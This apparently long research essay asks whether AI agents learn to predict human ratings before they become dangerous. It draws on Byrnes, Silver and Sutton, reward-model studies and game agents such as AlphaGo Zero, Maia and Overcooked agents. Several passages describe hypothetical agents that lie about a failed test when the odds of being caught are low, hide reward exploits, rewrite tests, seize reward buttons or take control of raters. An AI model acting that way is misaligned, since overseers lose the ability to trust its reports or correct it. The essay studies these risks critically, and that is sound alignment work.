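The problem is that people don't always prefer the text a model rates as more probable. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has ten extra words, each of which the model gives a probability of one half. The longer answer is then 1,024 times less probable, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the shorter one 99.9% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had already compared this kind of score with human choices. On pairs of summaries from models trained on human feedback, people preferred the more probable summary at most 50% of the time, while the team's reward models predicted the choice correctly 62% of the time. Using a larger language model to calculate the probabilities didn't reliably improve the predictions.

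The proof avoids this problem by assuming that authors write nearly optimally for one hidden reward, and that people judge answers by that same reward. But the web has millions of authors who want different things, and some of them lie or try to annoy each other. The accuracy guarantee is also weak for long answers. It limits the error in the predicted preference to αHε/2, where *H* is the number of words or word pieces and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability anywhere. If α is 1 and ε is only 0.01, the limit reaches 1, the largest possible error, at 200 word pieces. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims that the hidden reward is unique under a similar assumption about authors. Even if it is, it would be the reward that best explains the text, which could differ from what a rater wants.

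In experiments by Li and colleagues, the method picked the better answer in 70.2% of pairs on a standard test, about the same as the best of four trained reward models (70.1%). However, the method's score came from a model with further training in following instructions, so it can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

Another of their results supports the idea that one model can imitate many raters. The model chose correctly on 76.9% of academic pairs when prompted to judge as an academic would, but on 32.0% of the same pairs, well below chance, when prompted to judge for literature and art.

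A more modest claim is that a language model's internal activity contains much of the information needed to predict a rating, and that a few labels are enough to train a simple readout to extract it. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a readout that outperforms ordinary reward models with less than 0.005% of their parameters. The readout picks the best of several answers, which isn't quite the same as predicting a person's choice, but the result fits this claim better than the stronger claim that probable answers are good ones.

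### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Barnett claimed that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones, in response to MIRI's older worry that an AI would carry out a request in a way nobody wanted. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described an enchanted broom that fills a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett doubts that AI systems in the near future will fail dramatically at tasks like these. He thinks that MIRI expected two difficulties, specifying a function that matches human judgement and getting an AI to pursue it, and that language models have made the first much easier. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

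Yudkowsky, who had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human wishes, replied that Barnett had missed a step in the argument. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because giving an AI exactly the right goal takes a lot of information, and information in the AI's model of the world doesn't automatically become part of its goals. Another commenter on MIRI's side added that the main problem had always been aiming a superintelligence at any particular goal.

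Others thought that a good model of human judgement would also make it easier to aim an AI at the intended goal. If the AI already has such a model, its developers only need to point to it, perhaps with an instruction as short as "ask GPT what is good". One commenter said the difficulty depends on the goal's relative complexity, which is how much information it takes to specify the goal once the AI has its model of the world. The bound with *p* similarly implies that a learner that already represents most of a rule can easily pick it out from labels, even if the rule would be enormous to write out from nothing. The same commenter pointed out that training might still settle on another goal that is even simpler to specify.

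Yudkowsky's reply doesn't challenge the ordering claim for language models, because it disputes the use of an accurate prediction, not whether GPT-4 can make one. A remark by Soares, which Barnett quotes, is more relevant to agents trained from scratch. One possible reason for pessimism was that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI that had grown from a simple mathematical seed with very little exposure to people. Soares agrees that this reason doesn't apply to language models, but he doesn't recall anyone relying on it. He remembers people assuming that the AI could work out what it needed to know about human values by reading Wikipedia and looking at some humans, so even that confident assumption gave the AI access to human text.

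### An agent with no text behind it

Suppose developers repeat the experiment with saved copies of an agent trained from scratch, but compare each copy with a language model of similar ability. They give both the same few hundred human judgements of plans, in a form both can process, and ask them to predict the rest. If this view is right, the language model should do well and the agent badly. The gap should stay wide as the agent improves at engineering or strategy, because practice at those things teaches it very little about what people approve of. If Christiano is right, the gap should narrow as the agent gets more capable, at least for simple deceptions. If the gap closed for an agent that had read nothing and had hardly dealt with people, the view that early rating prediction depends on human text would be wrong.

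The agent's disadvantage might not last if developers tried to remove it. Collecting 14,000 labels is feasible. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 64,000, and Wang and colleagues found 15 million on a public website. In the idealised bound, 15 million labels would be enough for a set of more than 2^1,000,000 candidate rules. If the number of labels were the only obstacle, a well-funded developer could probably teach an agent about human ratings before it became dangerous.

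Getting labels for the right cases is harder. The bound guarantees accuracy only on cases from the same source as the labels, and people can't rate a dangerous plan that no one has thought of yet. Human writing covers betrayal, theft, blackmail and negligence in more settings than any labelling project could, so a language model is more likely to recognise an unfamiliar plan as one of these. An agent not trained on human text might need separate labels for each. A rater built on a language model could recognise such plans for the agent if somebody translated them into terms the rater could use.

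None of the experiments in this section removes human text while holding capability fixed. Every model in them that predicted real people's ratings either was pretrained on human text or used concepts taken from a model that was. The bigger reward models had learned more from that text, but they were also more capable in general. An experiment to separate the two effects would compare two systems that are equally good at programming, one pretrained on ordinary writing and the other on code and synthetic problems with all opinions removed. It would count how many human comparisons each needs to predict ratings equally accurately. Removing all the opinions would be hard, because code comments contain them too.

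## The view that human text matters for what an agent does with its predictions

Steven Byrnes expects powerful agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning to use their knowledge of people much as a seller of fake investments does. The seller can predict quite accurately what his customers would say if they knew the truth, and he uses that prediction to decide what to hide. Byrnes doesn't argue that such agents would predict people badly. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that hunters and soldiers also reason about the minds of the animals or people they are about to kill.

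On this view, an agent trained from scratch has no tendency to behave as people would wish, whereas a language model has some because it learned how to behave from human text. The ordering claim could therefore be true of an agent trained from scratch without making anyone safer, because the agent might predict objections long before it became dangerous and use the predictions to avoid getting caught.

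Take the agent that considers telling its operator that a failed test passed. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 if the operator believes the report, nothing if it admits the failure, and −20 if the operator catches the lie. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the expected reward for lying is

$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$$

The agent does better by lying whenever *p* is below one in three, even if it is certain that the operator would object. The objection affects the agent's choice only through *p*, and an agent that understands the operator better can estimate *p* better. Christiano's agent, by contrast, predicts that the plan would get a low rating and drops it whatever *p* is.

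In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that algorithms that search for the best means to an end turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", unless their programmers find a way to prevent it.

### How pretraining turns watching into doing

Pretraining a language model on text where the next letter is "a" makes it more likely to output "a" in that context. Its prediction of what a person would write is also what it writes. If it learns to predict that a polite shop assistant would apologise for a wrong delivery, it will apologise when someone gives it the shop assistant's part.

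Byrnes thinks nothing like this happens in people or in ordinary reinforcement learners. A person's brain predicts other people's speech as sounds, but it speaks by sending commands to the mouth and larynx, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. In his example, an observer who sees Ahmed in a queue can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. None of this makes the observer want to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. People often copy each other, but only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

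Human text also records fraud and bullying, and a base model can continue a scam email as smoothly as an apology. Pretraining supplies a wide range of human behaviour, and developers then train the model further to select the helpful part. Byrnes argues that most of this behaviour comes from people who care about others to some degree, so a chatbot that seems kind probably isn't hiding complete indifference.

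People don't get their concern for others from pretraining, so Byrnes has to explain it another way. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he proposes that the brain has an "Approval Reward". Someone who has Zoe's attention feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems upset. The reward extends to when they only imagine what Zoe would think, so they can take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching. In his account, this reward deters Alex from tricking Hugh.

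Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button after noticing that it has followed the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want its owner to notice it following the rules. The robot's reward depends on what its owner sees, while the human reward depends on what the person is thinking.

Language models behave somewhat as if they had an Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have one. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this would last in much more powerful language models. A reinforcement learner of the kind he studies would have such a reward only if its programmers built it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. So human text isn't strictly essential on this view. Developers already know how to get decent behaviour from text, but an artificial version of the human reward might also produce it.

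The evidence is thinner for the agents that worry Byrnes, artificial agents that learn to predict people well from experience alone, than for people and language models. Reinforcement learners have often exploited badly chosen rewards. In the racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by driving its boat in circles instead of following the course, but that agent knew nothing about people. Human sociopaths do know about people, but they have human brains and upbringings.

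### Language models pushed beyond human text

In 2026 Byrnes extended the argument to language models. He thinks an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by choosing actions for their consequences, and that today's language models rely almost entirely on imitation. In his view, either they will keep relying on it and never reach superintelligence, or someone will find a way to push them far beyond human data. In the second case, he expects the models to gain their new abilities by choosing actions for their consequences, and to become ruthless as they do.

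In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science and technology, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks the choice would have to depend on what the ideas achieve. Over the centuries, a growing share of the models' knowledge would come from that selection rather than from pretraining.

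A commenter replied that human inventors also keep the ideas that work, and their social instincts stop most of them from becoming ruthless. A language model that had learned something like those instincts by imitation might keep them as it made its own discoveries. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the process of learning in a way that carries over to a new subject. This is a reason to doubt that the models in the box would make progress, but it doesn't show that their copied instincts would fade if they did. The commenter wasn't confident in the argument, and guessed that in practice developers would probably create ruthless systems by accident.

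Byrnes was also less surprised by coding agents' kind behaviour than by their capability. On the podcast *Doom Debates* (2026), the host said that these agents had become far more capable than he expected while remaining friendly and willing to stop. Byrnes said that, if pressed, he would admit to some surprise at how powerful they had become. He still expects the greatest danger to come from a different kind of AI, so well-behaved language models do little to reassure him.

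### Silver and Sutton's plan for steering an agent

Byrnes's 2025 essay replied to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the earliest predecessor of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, because developers are running out of useful human data and because that data can't contain discoveries nobody has made.

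Silver is now trying to build such systems. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about his plans, he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly about a billion dollars. The essay *The Shape of the Ask* notes that in April 2026 he restated his case against relying on human data.

Silver and Sutton object to the kind of rating that Christiano's agent depends on. They call it "human prejudgement" because an expert judges an action without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather base the reward on an action's consequences, which people can still rate. For example, they think the opinion of someone who has eaten a cake is a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe. In Demski's terms, the agent aims for a good evaluation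 later, and the operator who believed the false test report would have given it a good evaluation.

In their proposal, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust how the network chooses and combines the measurements.

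Byrnes finds the description vague, but his best guess is that the reward would combine perhaps 100 measurements, each with its own adjustable weight. In the simplest case, this is

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100}$$

Each *x* is a measurement, such as steps taken, and each *w* is its weight. The agent learns to increase *r*, while a second process adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. It could let a small amount of human data guide a large amount of learning. A user who reports satisfaction once a day provides 365 numbers a year, while a heart-rate monitor that takes a reading every second provides about 31.5 million.

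The agent would probably become good at predicting how satisfied the user will say they are. Silver and Sutton suggest giving it a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. For a health assistant, these would include the user's heart rate, sleep and future conversations with the assistant. The conversations would give it a lot of practice at predicting the user's stated satisfaction, but very little at predicting what the user would think of methods they never find out about.

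Silver and Sutton think their approach could make agents safer in some ways. An agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. If someone had told it to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents work alone for long periods.

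### Byrnes's objections and the replies

Byrnes argues that an agent can increase almost any measurement in ways nobody wants. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. Adding the user's reported satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Changing how much each measurement counts doesn't help either if every combination rewards something dangerous.

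Silver and Sutton would presumably answer that users will catch these failures while they are small. A user who finds their step tracker in a paint shaker would complain, and the reward would then give less weight to steps. Byrnes agrees that this can work for quite a while, with developers switching the agent off, changing its reward and trying again. He expects it to fail once the agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects the user to object to the paint shaker has a reason to hide it.

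This is the opposite of the usual hope behind the ordering claim. Trial and error is safest while the agent is bad at predicting objections, because the agent doesn't yet know what to hide. If it learns to predict them well early on, its developers have less time to correct its reward.

One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that developers would have to solve the problem anyway. Agents that exploit their rewards would write convincing but wrong papers and programs that pass their tests but don't work, so they couldn't become extremely capable until someone found a remedy. Byrnes replied that a person could hold a reward button and press it only when sure of the result. For example, if the task is to earn a billion dollars, the person can wait until the money is in the bank and check where it came from. This would make the agent profitable, but the agent would still have a motive to take the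 button, and would do so once it could. He doesn't think the method would work for alignment research, because bad arguments can convince people.

Another reader suggested that reinforcement learning might give an agent a loose collection of attractions and aversions, as many human values seem to be, instead of an explicit plan to get reward. Byrnes's own example of people who avoid addictive drugs gives this some support, because they don't want to become addicted even though the drug would be rewarding. An agent's learned values could also differ from what rewards it, which makes it harder to be sure that the agent would force anyone to exercise. But if the rewards came from step counts and exam results, there is no particular reason to expect those values to include an aversion to deceiving people.

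Developers could also reward only short-term results, as in MONA, the Google DeepMind training method that Lindner discussed on AXRP. Byrnes notes that the MONA researchers see effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton see them as a benefit. He thinks MONA is too limiting, and regretfully agrees with Silver and Sutton that really powerful AI probably needs long-term goals.

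### A language model as the judge

Developers could also have a language model pretrained on human text rate an agent trained from scratch, much as Barnett thought people could ask GPT-4 what is good. The ordering claim could then hold for the world as a whole even if not for the agent.

One of Byrnes's complaints is that programmers have to write a reward function in source code, not natural language. A separate rater seems to address this, because a language model inside the reward function could apply an instruction such as "don't frighten the user". But Byrnes also considers rewards that contain a second learning system, and he expects the agent to still exploit them, though in different ways.

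The rater also has to understand what it is judging. A language-model agent usually writes some of its reasoning in words, whereas an agent trained from scratch may never have used words at all. Silver and Sutton expect agents to find more efficient ways to think than human language, and warn that this could make them harder to interpret. The rater might have only commands, network traffic and sensor readings to go on, and couldn't tell from a log recording a passed test that the agent had rewritten the test.

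Even a rater that can see everything relevant may become unreliable once an agent trains against it. Stiennon and colleagues measured this with their summariser. For a post *x* and a summary *y*, the training reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the summariser now gives to the summary, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The second term penalises drifting from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

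A made-up example shows how this can happen even with a very accurate rater. Suppose the quality of an agent's possible plans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rater scores every plan correctly except for one in 10,000, which is of average quality but gets the highest possible score. The agent generates a number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

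| Plans considered | Chance that at least one fools the rater | Average quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

The rater is right about 99.99% of plans in every row. A longer search helps at first because it finds better plans, but later hurts because it finds plans the rater overrates. If those overrated plans are harmful instead of average, the result in the last row is much worse than 0.

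Some kinds of error don't have this effect. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, considered a score equal to a plan's true value plus an error independent of that value. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, choosing the highest score keeps finding better plans. The commenter admitted that independence is a very strong assumption. Another commenter objected that when a rater is badly wrong about unfamiliar cases, the error depends on the case. In the table, the errors are rare but enormous, and they affect only mediocre plans.

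Reward models have improved a lot since 2020, and a newer one probably wouldn't give a high score to a row of question marks. But even the best one in *RewardBench 2* was much weaker at judging mathematics than at rejecting off-topic answers. The remaining errors are likely to be in answers that are hard to check, where a capable agent could also most easily gain from them. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in his replies to readers. A language model trained too hard against a reward model may print the same word over and over, which is useless but harmless. He worries about agents that remain competent while they exploit the reward.

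The penalty in the formula also protects a language model, such as a summariser, by keeping it close to its original model and therefore to human writing. This wouldn't work for an agent trained from scratch, because it began with random behaviour, and keeping it close to that would stop it from learning anything. Its developers could penalise departures from a later version instead, but that version would have no human habits to preserve.

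Developers could use the rater only to raise an alarm and never train the agent on its verdicts, so that the agent would get no direct reward for fooling the rater. But an agent that plans ahead and knows about the alarm could still try to avoid setting it off. Developers could also undermine the alarm by accident if they kept changing the agent until the alarm stopped.

### When early prediction is a cost

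The worries discussed so far are that an agent might predict ratings and ignore them, or fool the model that gives them. The 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* raises the possibility that early skill at predicting ratings could itself misdirect reward training.

Eli Tyre asks why a slightly inaccurate rating should be dangerous. The other speaker imagines an AI with one concept of human happiness and another of the process that produces its ratings. In training, pursuing either usually leads to the same action. But if the raters make mistakes in 50 of 1,000 cases, an AI that aims for high ratings gets the preferred rating every time, while one that aims for happiness gets it 950 times. Training therefore favours aiming for ratings, even though the AI understands what happiness is. The other speaker adds that if the raters knew everything, this advantage would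 disappear, but the AI could still settle on either aim.

After training, the two aims could lead the AI to act very differently. An AI that cares about the raters' responses might lock the raters into mechanical suits that make them press the thumbs-up button. An AI that cares about the records might fill the database with thumbs-up entries.

Tyre objects that trainers could simulate these situations and give them terrible ratings. The other speaker replies that an AI with an accurate model of its training would know that the people in the simulation aren't the ones rating it. It would leave the simulated people alone because the real raters are watching, and the training would reward that reasoning. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to take control of the real raters, even if it hadn't planned any deception.

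Tyre's better objection is that an AI may learn to avoid harming people before it clearly understands the rating process. Early in training, bad ratings for stabbing, shooting and freezing people could teach it something simpler, such as not harming anyone's body. That aversion might survive when the AI later works out how its raters think. But the AI would have to generalise by the right amount. If it generalises too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but see nothing wrong with using birch-handled ones. If it generalises too much, it will conclude that it should avoid bad ratings.

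The other speaker expects a very general intelligence to rely mostly on planning with a model of the world, and less on habits of this kind, though this partly depends on how the AI becomes powerful. Tyre isn't convinced, because GPT-4 seemed to him both fairly general and closer to a set of overlapping rules of thumb. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question. One test would be to tell only one of two copies of a language model that its rater favours long answers, then train both with that rater. If the worry is justified, the informed copy should learn to exploit the bias sooner, and should be more likely to stop writing long answers when told that a new rater prefers short ones.

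A language model is exposed to this problem because it learns about ratings and how people train AI during pretraining, before reward training begins. Some models now reason openly about what their scorer will reward. But pretraining also gives a model human habits, including the ones that Byrnes credits for its decent behaviour. Reward training could strengthen either those habits or the model's use of what it knows about ratings.

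An agent trained from scratch would start with neither. It might not understand its raters until late in training, which would leave time for it to acquire the simple aversions that Tyre hopes for. But it could acquire them only if its early rewards depended on how it treats people, and most of the signals that Silver and Sutton suggest measure something else.

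## How well agents trained without human data predict people

Christiano and people who think early rating prediction depends on human text disagree about how easily an agent trained from scratch would learn to predict people. Games are a convenient way to test this, because researchers can train an agent without human data, show it a position that a human player once faced, and see whether it picks the player's move. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2023, and the agents were small by current standards.

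### Guessing a professional's next move

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, starting from random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network that takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network's outputs to match the search's choices and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

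The researchers also trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in games between human amateurs. They then tested how often each network's top-ranked move matched the move played in professional games. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of the time, the self-play network 49.0%, and a larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, 51.3%. A Go board has 361 points, so random guesses would almost never match.

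The self-play network therefore came within about five percentage points of the human-trained one without seeing any human games. It was also part of a much stronger player, which beat the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting training.

The likely explanation is that professionals and the program both choose moves to win, so a strong program's own choice can often predict a professional's. The team's test of predicting the winners of professional games fits this explanation. The self-play networks had errors of 0.177 and 0.180, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network, on a scale where calling every game even scores 0.25. (One sentence in the manuscript has this comparison reversed, but the table of errors favours self-play.) The winner depends mostly on the position, which the self-play networks evaluated more accurately.

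The comparison of moves may slightly favor self-play. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, and it predicted amateur moves more accurately, at 60.4%. Silver and colleagues give no self-play figure for amateur games, in which players more often choose bad moves.

AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it learned "ladders", a kind of capture that human beginners learn early, only late in its training. The order in which people learn things is therefore a poor guide to when an agent trained from scratch will learn them.

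### Predicting players who make mistakes

Amateurs are a harder test, because looking for the best move won't predict their mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1525. They took 10,000 games at each of nine skill levels, from 1100 to 1900. After they discarded openings and hurried moves, each level had roughly 500,000 positions.

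The researchers compared three families of chess program. They tested Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, at several stages of its self-play training. Stockfish is a conventional engine that searches ahead and evaluates positions with rules written by experts. Maia, their own program, uses a network based on Leela's, but they trained it to predict human moves. They trained a separate version for each skill level, each on 12 million human games.

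| Program | Share of human moves matched, at the skill level it predicts best |
|---|---|
| Leela, rated 1000 | 26.3% |
| Leela, rated 1600 | 31.4% |
| Leela, rated 2200 | 37.1% |
| Leela, rated 2700 | 40.2% |
| Leela, rated 3200 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

Leela's ratings are on its own scale, where 3000 is superhuman. The Leela rows come close to the experiment with saved copies, because they show one kind of agent at successive stages of learning from scratch. Its predictions of people improve as it gets better at chess, which is the direction Christiano's view would suggest. But even at superhuman strength, its best result is 46%, the same as the worst result of any Maia version, which came from the version trained on players rated 1900 when it predicted players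 rated 1100. In chess, self-play produced an agent that could beat people before it produced one that could predict them as well as a network trained on human games.

Leela's accuracy also hardly changed with the players' ratings. The version rated 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, while each Maia version predicted moves best near the rating it had trained on. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes, so those mistakes follow patterns that an engine doesn't learn from self-play. Weakening an engine doesn't reproduce them either. The earliest Leela version plays badly but rarely makes the same bad moves as a weak human.

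Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it search through possible continuations before choosing. The search presumably shifts its choice towards the best move and away from the one a person would naturally play.

Later researchers have continued to use human games. *Maia-2* (2024) proposes a unified model, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treats Maia as the state of the art and uses it as the baseline.

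### Why an agent can beat people without predicting them

An agent that plans for the worst case in a two-player contest doesn't need to foresee its opponent's mistakes, because they can only help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. An agent turns right, expecting 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent turns left because it expects its partner to make the best choice, which would give them both 8. The partner chooses differently and they get 1, the worst possible result.

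Superhuman play against people is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands them. The same reasoning suggests an agent could become dangerous in a direct contest with people while predicting them badly, if its plans would work even against people's best response. This reasoning doesn't apply to plans that depend on persuading someone, because those need the person to react in a particular way.

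Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns them a shared reward of 20. The researchers trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with a small population of similar agents. They trained another agent with a model that imitated human players. To build this model, they recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used about half of them as training data.

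Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. These results exclude 41 games in which something had broken or people were mostly testing the agent's limits. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

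In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk round in one direction, and kept bumping into anyone who went the other way until that person gave up. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

The team also measured prediction directly, by checking the probability each agent gave to a person's next action. The self-play agents did poorly, and they most often gave high probability to an action the person didn't take. Some of their probabilities were so close to zero that the researchers set a minimum of one in 1,000 to keep the calculation from breaking down. Under the logarithmic penalty used for reward models, giving the person's actual action that minimum probability incurs a penalty of −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, compared with 1.8 for spreading the probability evenly over the six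 possible actions.

### Conventions that self-play doesn't find

The same problem appears in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. Players reveal their orders simultaneously and must cooperate with rivals for a while to succeed. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human games.

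DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full version, an agent based on human data lost by a wide margin when all its opponents were copies of DORA. But a single DORA did no better than average when all its opponents were agents based on human data. The opponents in these tests were programs, so the evidence about human players is indirect.

More self-play might not have helped. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France, and both systems work. An agent can't discover which one a country uses by simulating traffic with copies of itself, no matter how long it tries. It has to watch the country's drivers or read about them.

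Planning can be combined with a small amount of human guidance. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes earlier work in which an agent searched for strong moves but was penalised for straying from an imitation of human players, much as Stiennon and colleagues' summariser was penalised for drifting from its original model. This method predicted human moves at least as well as imitation alone and played considerably better. Search had made Maia's predictions worse, so the penalty probably matters a lot.

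### Practising with a varied crowd

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) suspected that self-play agents were bad partners because they had trained only with themselves. The team trained 32 *Overcooked* agents by self-play, each starting from different random weights, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained copy of each. They then trained a new agent with all 96 copies. The fully trained copies had different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and the others were as clumsy as beginners.

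The researchers recruited 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each, with several types of agent. Teams with the new agent served more soup than teams with a self-play agent or an agent that had practised with a model imitating people. People also preferred the new agent to both, although its lead over the one trained with human data was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

The new agent needed the clumsy partners to do well. It and a simulated human served an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had practised with fully trained partners alone. The number of agents it practised with mattered less. Practising with copies of four agents gave 8.4 soups, compared with 10.6 for 32 agents and 10.8 for 128.

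This is the best evidence in these studies that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without any human data. But the imitation model it beat was trained on very little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded 25 games between people and trained the model on half of that play, which is about 50 minutes of cooking at the speed of their later study. Training it on a few hundred hours of play might have changed the result.

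An agent can also work well with people without predicting them, just as a driver who leaves plenty of room can cope with erratic cyclists without knowing where they will turn. The study measured soups and preferences, and didn't report how often the agent could guess a person's next action. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined this question for another *Overcooked* agent, which scored higher with its 25 human partners than people did with an expert human (p = 0.045). Of 5,000 observations from those games, 2,349 clearly fitted one of the conventions under study. In the rest, the agent may have done well without identifying what its partner was doing, because its training had covered a wide range of situations.

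Agents trained without human data can fail to adapt when a person wants something unusual. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup, and a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignores this and adds onions to the pot, making a mixed soup that is worth nothing. The agent gains nothing either, so it isn't pursuing its own reward at the person's expense. It had practised only with partners trained to earn as many points as possible, none of which had a favourite ingredient.

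The proposed remedy is to add practice partners with various made-up preferences. This should help with the preference for tomatoes, but only because someone thought to include it. Researchers still use *Overcooked* to test cooperation with strangers. *CooT* (2025), which aims to have agents adapt to a partner during play, had people cook with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

### Learning a human judgement without text

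All the studies so far test whether agents can predict or fit in with what people do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), released in June 2017, the same month as Christiano's *Corrigibility*, looks at what people prefer. The study trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the usual score. Instead, a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that better fitted a short description of the task.

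A network that had no language model underneath it learned to predict these choices. It gave a score to each moment, added up the scores over a clip, and used the difference between two clips' totals to calculate a probability, with the same logistic function that later reward models use. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If *P* is the probability from the formula, the adjusted probability is

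$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

so the network could never be more than 95% sure of a choice. The agent trained to get high predicted scores, while people went on comparing clips of whatever it was doing by then.

The team used few human comparisons. Each simulated robot task took 700, and across all tasks the number per task ranged from several hundred to several thousand. A comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. About an hour, or roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons at that pace, was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, for which nobody had a formula.

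This shows that a predictor doesn't always need human text to learn a human judgement from few labels. But in the robot tasks, the original reward was a simple function of distances, positions and speeds, so the network only had to find a fairly short rule. By the idealised bound given earlier, 700 labels would be enough to choose among about 2⁴⁶ candidate rules. People could also make the judgement from a two-second clip. Whether a plan misleads its operator depends on what the operator believes and what happened earlier, which a short clip of a robot's movements doesn't show.

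Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because it stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the predictor. This was safe because a simulated robot hurts nobody when it falls over. The same method wouldn't be safe for catastrophic plans, because the agent would have to try one before people could rate it.

### From moves to ratings

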